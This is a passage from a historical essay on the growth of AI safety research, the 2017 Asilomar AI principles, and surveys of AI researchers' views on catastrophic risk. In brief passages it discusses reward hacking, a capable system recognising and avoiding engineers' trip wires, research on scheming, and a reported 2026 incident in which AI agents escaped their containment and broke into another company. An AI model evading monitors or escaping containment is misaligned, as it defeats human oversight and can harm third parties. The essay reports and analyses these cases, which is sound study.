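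MIRI benefited from these openings. MIRI (2016) lists three of its papers at the 2016 AAAI workshop, including one that formalised Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would all seek resources. Workshops are easier to get into than a conference's main programme, but MIRI's researchers and associates also had papers at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. One of those papers, co-written by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, was about agents that people can safely interrupt.

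MIRI's research team grew from three people to six in 2015. Most of the roughly $1.58 million MIRI raised that year came from donors other than the institute, whose grants supplied $166,943.

### How much did it grow, and why?

The field is far larger now than when these grants began. Transformer reported in about late 2025 that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". That one funder was giving roughly 40 times as much per year as the 2015 round provided. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and it had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

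These figures measure money and ambition, not the number of working researchers or the share of AI research that concerns safety. That share could stay small even while safety research grows quickly, because the rest of AI has grown so fast. Both measures also depend on what counts as safety research. The 2015 programme funded a project on helping people write programs by giving examples, which a strict definition would exclude.

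The timing suggests that the letter and grants weren't the main cause of the recent growth. If MATS applications rose twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, the rise began around when ChatGPT was released, almost eight years after the Puerto Rico conference. Anyone with a browser could then see language models make up facts, flatter users and ignore instructions, so students no longer had to rely on hypothetical examples such as a cleaning robot. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and that academia has no shortage of students who want to work on it.

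The company laboratories came between the grants and the chatbots. DeepMind and OpenAI offered researchers better pay and more computing power than universities did, and for some years considerable freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. Some of these laboratories would probably have hired people to work on safety even without the letter. Shane Legg was worried about AI risk before he co-founded DeepMind, and companies need people to fix products that behave unpredictably.

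Still, the early money may have mattered more than its size suggests. When language models made the problems visible, some people had already worked on them for years and had a shared vocabulary for describing them. Christiano's 2015 grant gave him $50,000 to study systems that do what a human overseer would have done if consulted. By the time of Transformer's report, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He might well have got there without the grant, since he had already been writing about these ideas. Most plausibly, the grants and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* started a small academic field, which companies then enlarged and chatbots made popular.

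### Do academics choose the easy problems?

A researcher who needs publications will look for problems that yield results in a year or two. Another commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that this leads academics to study current systems and small subproblems, and to neglect the central difficulty of controlling a much more capable system. The commenter wrote that universities might solve alignment in a hundred years, but people need it solved in ten.

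*The role of academia in AI Safety* concedes that some of this will happen, but defends academic publishing because it forces people to state a problem precisely and offer a concrete solution. Its author thought that researchers chasing a slightly wrong measure would be better off than researchers who couldn't tell whether they were making progress. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had worked in much this way.

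They also argued about interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. One side pointed out that Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made much of the progress in understanding what individual parts of a neural network do. The other replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Neither example does much to settle the argument, because the two lines of research have different aims.

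Human feedback is a better test. It began as a tractable subproblem and led to experiments within a year, and companies now depend on it. A critic would seem right to reply that human feedback makes chatbots more helpful but doesn't show that anyone could control a superintelligence, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand.

 

The disagreement is about whether methods that work on weak systems will still work on powerful ones. One defence against reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues proposed was a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone, so that engineers can catch a system that exploits it. They warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing harm in less obvious ways. A successful experiment on today's systems could therefore give false reassurance about more powerful ones.

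### Or do they talk only to each other?

Transformer makes nearly the opposite complaint, that safety researchers left academia and lost its discipline. Many publish on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally doesn't guarantee membership. They often share funders, offices and friends. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the established conferences.

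Insularity can also affect what people conclude. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language research of 50 years ago, whose authors saw more in the animals' signs than was there. People who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into an odd transcript. (Transformer is itself mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from inside the circle.)

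Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Review in computer science is also often poor, with overworked academics handing papers to ChatGPT. Most machine learning researchers now post their papers online before review, so safety researchers are not unusual in doing so.

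These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but weaker reasons not to ask strangers to check the work, since researchers can do that after posting it. The 2015 grants show that mixed review was possible. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community, although it also heard that some applicants were concerned about who was on the panel.

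In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing at the usual machine learning conferences. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

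## What did the 2017 Asilomar principles commit anyone to?

From 5 to 8 January 2017, two years after Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the sceptical AAAI panel had met in 2009. The conference produced 23 principles for the development of AI. The 2015 letter had left out the words "superintelligence" and "risk", but the Asilomar principles contain both, along with "existential". They didn't commit anyone to a particular action. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described them as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

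### An afternoon on superintelligence

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 160 participants, including Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Google co-founder Larry Page, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis gave talks on human-level AI, and Andrew Ng joined a panel on how AI was automating work.

The programme resembled the one in Puerto Rico. Friday was mostly about the economy. On Saturday morning the speakers discussed whether anyone would build human-level AI, and a three-hour session on superintelligence began at three that afternoon. Sunday was about law, policy and ethics.

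Scott Alexander attended and thought the order of topics helped. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, he joked that researchers could tell their friends they were going to hear about Go players who had lost their jobs to DeepMind's AlphaGo, then claim they had listened to Elon Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area. Many prestigious researchers attended, including public sceptics, and they heard other prestigious people get applause for calling for "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research.

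One speaker told of a postdoc who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was studying it too and hiding it from everyone else. This is the threshold model with two people, each waiting for the other. The anecdote is second-hand and doesn't show how many such pairs there were.

Alexander thought the conference had done a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Without real agreement, this would be a shared belief rather than knowledge, since people can't know something false. A conference can create that belief because a sceptic who claps politely looks the same as a convert. The belief can be enough to make a subject respectable, but an outsider who takes the applause as expert endorsement will be misled.

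### Ninety per cent

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers went through earlier reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the list heavily before the meeting.

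At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts, wrote several new principles, reworded others, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed partly because of the first step, which he described to the institute's interviewer as "something like a meta-analysis" of lists from Stanford, the White House and the engineering society IEEE (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them. Some people rolled their eyes, and his girlfriend told him that other tables had almost come to blows.

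Requiring 90% approval for each principle makes platitudes likely. In a group of 160, 17 people can block a principle, so a claim that a small minority disputes will probably fail. AI researchers disputed how likely a catastrophe was and how soon it might come, and the principles give no estimate of either. The rule also favours wording that many people can interpret in their own way.

In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, complained that the principle on risks was too vague. He offered a version with "more teeth", which would have stated that machines able to learn and plan as well as people across many domains pose "enormous global accident risks" if developers mishandle them. He also said the principle leaves out the claim that many ways of building superhuman AI, including the default ones, carry an appreciable existential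 risk, which is close to the whole argument for AI risk. The interview appeared two months after the conference, so participants may never have voted on his wording. It would probably have lost if they had, because they included LeCun and other sceptics.

The rule applied to each principle separately, which allows for more disagreement than the figure of 90% suggests. If 10% of the participants object to each of 23 principles, the average participant objects to 2.3 of them. Every person in the room could therefore have rejected two principles without stopping any. If the objections were spread at random, the share of participants who accepted the whole list would be

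$$0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. The real share was surely higher, because some principles must have had nearly unanimous support and the objections probably came from the same few people. But "90% support" doesn't mean that 90% of the participants supported the list.

### What the principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups of principles. The five on research call for beneficial AI, funding to study how to achieve it, contact with policymakers, and trust and cooperation among developers. The 13 on ethics and values cover topics such as privacy, explanations for court decisions, sharing the wealth that AI creates, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five, headed "Longer-term Issues", cover most of what mattered to people raising concerns about AI risk.

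The race-avoidance principle, one of the principles on research, is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". In 2017 there were no formal safety standards for AI, so a team that endorsed the principle could not know which practices it had agreed to avoid.

The first longer-term principle, on capability caution, is that since there was no consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This request is modest but one-sided, because it doesn't also warn against assuming that AI will become enormously capable. The next principle, on importance, is that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life" and deserves care and resources to match. Almost anyone could agree with this, since it presents the change only as a possibility.

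The principle on risks calls for precautions "commensurate with their expected impact", which usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people gives 800 million expected deaths. Lin gave the example of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%, which gives 80. People holding these two estimates can both sign the principle while differing by a factor of ten million about how much effort it requires.

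Lin also worried about the opposite problem, that with a large enough harm, even a tiny probability produces an alarming number. If the second person also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, 80 deaths become more than 10,000. He wanted to know whether "commensurate" referred to the probability, the damage or the product of the two, since each could lead to a different policy.

The principle on recursive self-improvement is the most striking, because the AAAI panel that met at Asilomar eight years earlier had come away sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In 2017, at least 90% of a group that included several members of that panel agreed that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous, need "strict safety and control measures". But the principle applies only if someone builds such a system, so a researcher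 who thinks nobody ever will can accept it without committing to anything. It also covers only systems *designed* to improve themselves, which leaves out one that starts doing so unexpectedly.

The last principle, on the common good, is that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, rather than for one state or organisation. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious principle, and thought the hard part was finding out which ideals people share. The principle permits developing superintelligence, which the institute later wanted to prohibit.

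Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must": those on risks, recursive self-improvement, and liberty and privacy. Most of the others use "should". The first two, which are long-term principles, require that risks "be subject to" planning and that self-improving systems "be subject to" control, without specifying who has to act.

### How could he disagree?

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many principles and thought some mattered far more than others, which the unranked list didn't show. Many would also hold for biotechnology or pesticides, so he felt that applying them only to AI implied that AI was unusually worrying.

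He agreed with the principle on capability caution because he opposes unjustified assumptions about anything, but he was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He had the same trouble with the principle on risks. "How could I disagree?" he asked, since nobody thinks people should ignore the risks of a technology. But he rejected the premise behind it, that AI has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He was much more worried about unemployment, and about terrorists programming an AI to kill Americans.

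Weld thought the danger of a system depends less on its intelligence than on its power to act. AlphaGo couldn't hurt anyone, but a much less intelligent automated system lost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Although he disagreed with the advocates that there was an emergency, he concluded that people would need to work out how to constrain powerful systems well before anyone built a general AI, and he applauded those who studied the long-term problem.

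For *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) asked others about capability caution and found that they accepted it for reasons that had little to do with Weld's scepticism. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wanted safety researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for the worst. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM, which sold AI, didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be".

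A signature is therefore even weaker evidence of individual beliefs than it was in 2015, because it covers 23 statements without ranking them. Over 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017 (CSER, 2017), and the institute's website now shows 5,720 signatures. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2023 resolution, which divides this total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others (AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023). The total is about half that of the 2015 letter, and fewer than a third of the signatories are researchers in the field.

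### The meeting they were imitating

Like the AAAI panel before it, the institute drew on the symbolism of the February 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had paused some of their experiments before they met, but AI researchers had not paused any of their work.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for MIRI, describes the earlier events. In 1972, Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, which lives in people, but Berg stopped after another scientist objected. In July 1974, a committee that Berg chaired called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Some biologists disagreed with it, but all of them complied.

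The biologists who met in 1975 had to decide whether to end the moratorium, and on what conditions. They recommended that research continue behind physical and biological barriers, and the US National Institutes of Health then made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, and the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document, but their opposition didn't exempt them from the rules. The organisers could overrule eminent opponents because a funder enforced the guidelines. The 2017 organisers, by contrast, dropped any principle that well over a tenth of the participants opposed.

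Grace also noted that some of the most respected people in molecular biology led the 1975 effort, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. By 2017, Russell and a few others had narrowed that gap. But unlike the biologists, AI researchers had no specific experiment to stop. Whether the 1975 effort succeeded is also open to interpretation, since its guidelines became looser as evidence accumulated and placed few constraints on research by 2015.

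In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute borrowed the worst parts of the earlier model. They point out that in the 1970s a moratorium gave experts time to write rules, whereas the institute published its principles first and called for a pause six years later. They also object that an invited group, many with money at stake in AI, presumed to speak for humanity. Some of the 1975 organisers had also come to doubt the model. At a reunion in 2000, participants agreed that it no longer suited biotechnology, partly because companies now had too much at stake. Berg wrote in 2008 that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate research.

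This is a serious objection to copying Asilomar in a field that companies already led. Other parts of Blue and Hogan's case are weaker. They put attendance at over 1,000, and they list the AI critic Meredith Whittaker as conspicuously absent, although she is in the conference photograph. They also accuse the conference of concentrating on doomsday speculation at the expense of existing harms, but most of the programme was about other subjects, and only five of the 23 principles are in the long-term group.

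Asilomar has kept its symbolic importance. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met there to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), the Secretariat of the "Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares" conference called the result the first statement of "an ongoing Asilomar Process".

### Bill Hibbard declines

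Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces and attended the Puerto Rico conference, wasn't invited in 2017 and refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that only two principles dealt with transparency. One was that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the other was that AI used in court decisions should give an explanation a competent person can check. He wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of *all* advanced AI systems.

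Hibbard argued that the effects of such systems would often be too subtle for people to notice. A machine that someone talks to all day could shift that person's politics without causing any identifiable harm, so nobody would think to ask for an explanation. Because "human values" and the idea of a healthy society are ambiguous, the public would have to trust technology companies to interpret them fairly.

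Critics could object that publishing the methods would help malicious people build dangerous AI. Hibbard answered that Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, so respectable companies need watching too. He also thought malicious developers would lack data more than algorithms, and that governments could detect them by the electricity and computing power they used. His point about detection is less convincing, because governments would need a way to tell a dangerous project from any other large data centre.

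Hibbard thought he could have argued for a stronger principle if he had been there, but the 90% rule would have made it hard to pass. The speakers on the main programme included at least 18 people from technology companies and OpenAI, about the number needed to block a principle, and Hibbard's proposal would have required their employers to reveal trade secrets.

### Cooperating while racing

The principles had no mechanism for enforcement or revision. Gizmodo observed that developers could violate them and "face no consequences". Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, defended their vagueness as useful at an early stage and hoped people would interpret the goal of beneficial AI "in many ways". In the same article, Lin thought even norms without legal force could work. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but, he said, followed it anyway because breaking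 the norm would have been too politically damaging.

Landmines are a favourable case for norms because investigators can find them. An outsider would find it much harder to discover that a laboratory had shortened its safety tests by two weeks. Lin himself was gloomier in his interview with Conn, saying that if norms were the primary line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

The principles influenced later writing, though it is hard to tell how much. Blue and Hogan credit them with setting the agenda for later frameworks. But the organisers had compiled their list from earlier ones, so a later list could resemble it because both drew on the same ideas. The clearest case of influence is the institute's own letter of March 2023. Its drafters quoted the importance principle, which nearly everyone had accepted, and complained that nobody was planning for AI with the care it called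 for. They used it to support a pause that many signatories of the principles had never endorsed.

Experts later also agreed on more specific advice. GovAI surveyed 92 experts on 50 statements about what leading AI laboratories should do, and the 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. The 41 who didn't reply may have been less enthusiastic, and the experts' agreement didn't ensure that laboratories would follow the advice.

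Race avoidance is the best test of whether the principles changed behaviour, because it asked something of the very people in the room. It also asked them to act against their interests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it pays to defect. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to take care or cut corners, and the pairs of numbers are the benefits to A and B:

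| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by cutting corners. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to take care changes the result only if breaking it costs more than one point, for example through a fine or the loss of customers. The race-avoidance principle attaches no such cost. (The problem may be milder than this in practice, since a laboratory that causes a disaster also hurts itself.)

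Weld made a similar complaint about the principle on autonomous weapons, asking "what force does the principle have" if each side in an arms race would say it was only making its own weapons more accurate and that the other should relax.

Musk signed the principles, and within months he was saying that AI companies "kind of have to race" because otherwise a competitor "will crush you" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*). He meant this as a warning, but he later founded an AI company. Susan Craw, an AI professor whom Conn interviewed for the article, thought the principle would be hard to police unless people simply accepted it.

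Nobody can prove that a particular signatory broke the principle, because it doesn't define a safety standard or specify how much cooperation is enough. But the race to the bottom it was meant to prevent is still treated as a real danger in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which recommends that laboratories coordinate on safety research, much as the Asilomar participants had agreed they should. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one respondent traced possible catastrophes to corner-cutting and pressure to release systems quickly. Another thought there were easy remedies, such as a jointly owned insurance company that would set minimum standards for developers and police them, giving each a financial reason to comply.

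In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. They included Dario Amodei, who spoke at Asilomar as an OpenAI researcher and now heads the AI company Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who signed the Asilomar principles as a Berkeley professor and now leads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

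## Did AI researchers change their minds?

People could sign the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles without saying how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Survey teams have asked AI researchers more directly. Their results bear on whether AI risk became an acceptable subject, whether researchers came to believe in it, and whether they acted on that belief. The subject did become acceptable, but there is much less evidence that the typical researcher's estimate of the danger rose. For years, few of those who accepted the argument thought it deserved much work.

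Some researchers were worried long before anyone organised to persuade them. In 1972 Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. One question asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recalls that poll and reports their own, from 2012 and 2013. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, ran a rival poll in 2016. The same year, Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, began a series of surveys, whose methods she defends in its *FAQ*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) later examined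 researchers' worries more closely.

| Survey | Replies | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Chance that machines able to do most human jobs lead to existential catastrophe | Mean 18% |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 of 193 (41%) | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 25% said never |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (22%) | Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | Median 5% |
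| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Chance of human extinction or similar | Median at least 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 (4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% or 78% agreed |

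(Field's table has the lower figure and the abstract the higher one.)

### Who replied

Müller and Bostrom emailed four groups, and the people keenest on human-level AI were the most likely to reply. Of those who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% replied, compared with 10% of the members of the Greek AI association. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. The Oxford group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average. The 29 who replied from a list of the field's 100 most-cited authors put it at 8%, and the Greek researchers put it at 6%. The overall average of 18% depends heavily on who had attended Müller and Bostrom's conferences.

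Etzioni distrusted this sample. He asked AAAI fellows a single question about when superintelligence would arrive, and 92.5% answered "never" or "more than 25 years". He considered that beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he concluded that experts did not see a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were too early. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is decades away. They also noted that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom had put at least a 15% chance on a bad or extremely bad outcome. In response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but didn't answer the objection that he had never asked about a threat.

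Dafoe and Russell were right about the logic, though their claim about leading researchers was based on 29 people. The two polls may not have disagreed about timing. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that they look similar if we compare Etzioni's result with the date by which Bostrom's respondents were 90% sure human-level AI would exist.

AI Impacts avoided the worst of these problems by writing to authors at leading conferences. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 of them, paid those who took part, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, so the people most worried about AI can't have produced that figure. But people who have barely considered a question may say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't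 rule it out".

Self-selection can greatly affect the answers. When organisers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard a version of the same question, the average answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### How the question was worded

Small changes in wording can move answers by decades. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so in every occupation. These are nearly the same question. As Scott Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex, the date by which researchers expected an even chance was 2062 for tasks and 2139 for occupations. He thought this made it hard to argue that they had a strong opinion at all. (Alexander disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.)

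Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who helped launch the 2015 letter, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Asking for the probability of extinction does suggest that extinction is a serious possibility.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, avoided this by letting people write down whatever worried them most. About 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs and 3% existential risk. The last figure may understate concern about AI risk, because another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with it. The survey also had a very low response rate, and the 7.6% they report includes people who started the survey but never finished.

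Researchers could give both sets of answers without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and widespread misinformation at 90% may well name misinformation as the main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues measured what came to mind first, while AI Impacts measured how likely researchers thought one outcome was.

### Is there a trend?

Much of the gap between the 18% from 2012–13 and the 5% from 2016 could come from different ways of averaging rather than a fall in worry. Müller and Bostrom reported the *mean* chance of catastrophe, while AI Impacts usually reports the *median*, the answer in the middle. In 2023 the same set of answers had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

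The fairest comparison is within the AI Impacts series because its wording has stayed almost the same. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. The Asilomar principles, most of the growth of safety research and the release of ChatGPT all came between those two surveys. The comparison is imperfect because AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six, and a median can stay still while opinions at the extremes move. Still, if the insider strategy had made the typical researcher much more afraid, some of that change should have shown up by October 2023.

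Researchers' views on what should be done may have changed more. In 2016, 47% thought society should give AI safety research more priority. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found "broad agreement" on this in 2023, but disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That question was about policy, so their answers don't show whether they would still answer 5%.

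### Polite indifference

By about 2016, David Krueger faced less open mockery, and other researchers thought it fine for somebody to work on speculative questions. But he found it strange that they had so little interest in whether their own work might end in disaster. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

The 2016 survey fits his account well. AI Impacts showed researchers a passage in which Russell explained why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But only 5% put the problem among the most important in the field, and only about 8% thought that working on it *now* was more valuable than working on other problems.

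Field's respondents were similarly divided. The sample is small and includes fellows of the Cambridge safety programme where Field worked, so it probably leans towards concern. Even so, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks "are generally overstated". If 77% also thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These respondents may think researchers have a professional duty to be concerned about even unlikely catastrophes.

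Many researchers hadn't studied the argument. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, or knew it only by name. The least concerned people also knew the least about such ideas. Field concluded that advocates should start by explaining the concepts, but the lack of concern could instead be causing the lack of knowledge, since people who find a worry implausible have little reason to read about it.

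### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for deep learning publicly changed their minds in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further.

Hinton explained his change of mind mostly by pointing to the systems themselves. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the largest language models at a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. A thousand copies of a model could also each study something different and share what they learned by exchanging their connection strengths, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words.

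Yoshua Bengio also changed his estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. He had expected it to take decades or even centuries, but in July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that it might take between 5 and 20 years. The same year he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at "twenty percent", a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Bengio had known of the arguments for years. He has said he was slow to be persuaded partly because it is hard to accept that your life's work might do great harm.

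Both men signed the 2015 letter without becoming alarmed, but became alarmed within months of using ChatGPT and its successors. Earlier arguments therefore did not convert them by themselves, and they mostly credit what they saw. But a chatbot that explains jokes and passes exams shows only that machines are becoming capable. To conclude that people might lose control, the two men also needed a reason to expect capable machines to resist human control. Hinton's reason is that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will find that gaining more control helps with almost any task, which is essentially what Omohundro had argued in 2008. The advocates had thus already developed an explanation that the two men could adopt once the machines had impressed them.

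These are recollections, and people aren't always good judges of what changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, saw the same systems and knew the same arguments but did not change his mind.

### The case for not worrying

LeCun considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero. His best argument is that language models lack an essential understanding of how the physical world behaves. Children learn this by looking, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest models had read by 2024. He expects human-level AI to need a different design, and thinks it is too early to work on making it safe when nobody knows how to build it. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would work on such a design.

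He also argues that the wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and has nothing to do with intelligence. He says engineers will give machines their objectives, with guardrails, and improve them by trial and error, as they did with aircraft. This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose chess robot has no wish to dominate anyone and resists only because of the goal its engineers gave it. Trial and error could still deal with that if the early failures are small enough to survive.

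Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He later made the more substantial point that AI might reduce the total risk of extinction by helping people deal with pandemics or asteroids. A survey that covers only deaths caused by AI doesn't measure this possible benefit. Ng also finds the scenarios too vague to test. In 2023 he tried to get GPT-4 to start an imaginary nuclear war, and it refused. The experiment is some evidence about misuse, but little evidence about systems that pursue their own goals.

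These views are common among less famous researchers. In Field's sample, 42% thought human-level AI was too far off to be worth worrying about, 37% expected future systems to be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The last view has become harder to hold without qualification. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI then paused some of its development work, so people could still respond, but only after the break-in.

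In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists more than 30 objections of this sort and compares the people who make them to climate change deniers. He also complains that most AI researchers are the wrong experts. Someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. The point is fair but awkward for a strategy built on the authority of AI researchers, because it implies that Hinton's skill at building AI doesn't qualify him to confirm the danger, just as LeCun's doesn't qualify him to dismiss it.

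### Forecasts that failed early

The most common reason for not working on the problem was that it was "too far off", but researchers' forecasts have been poor. In 2016 they expected machines to take nearly 50 years to do original high-level mathematical research, and it took about ten. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 and a Le Monde report in which a mathematician laments, "They have annihilated my field of research."

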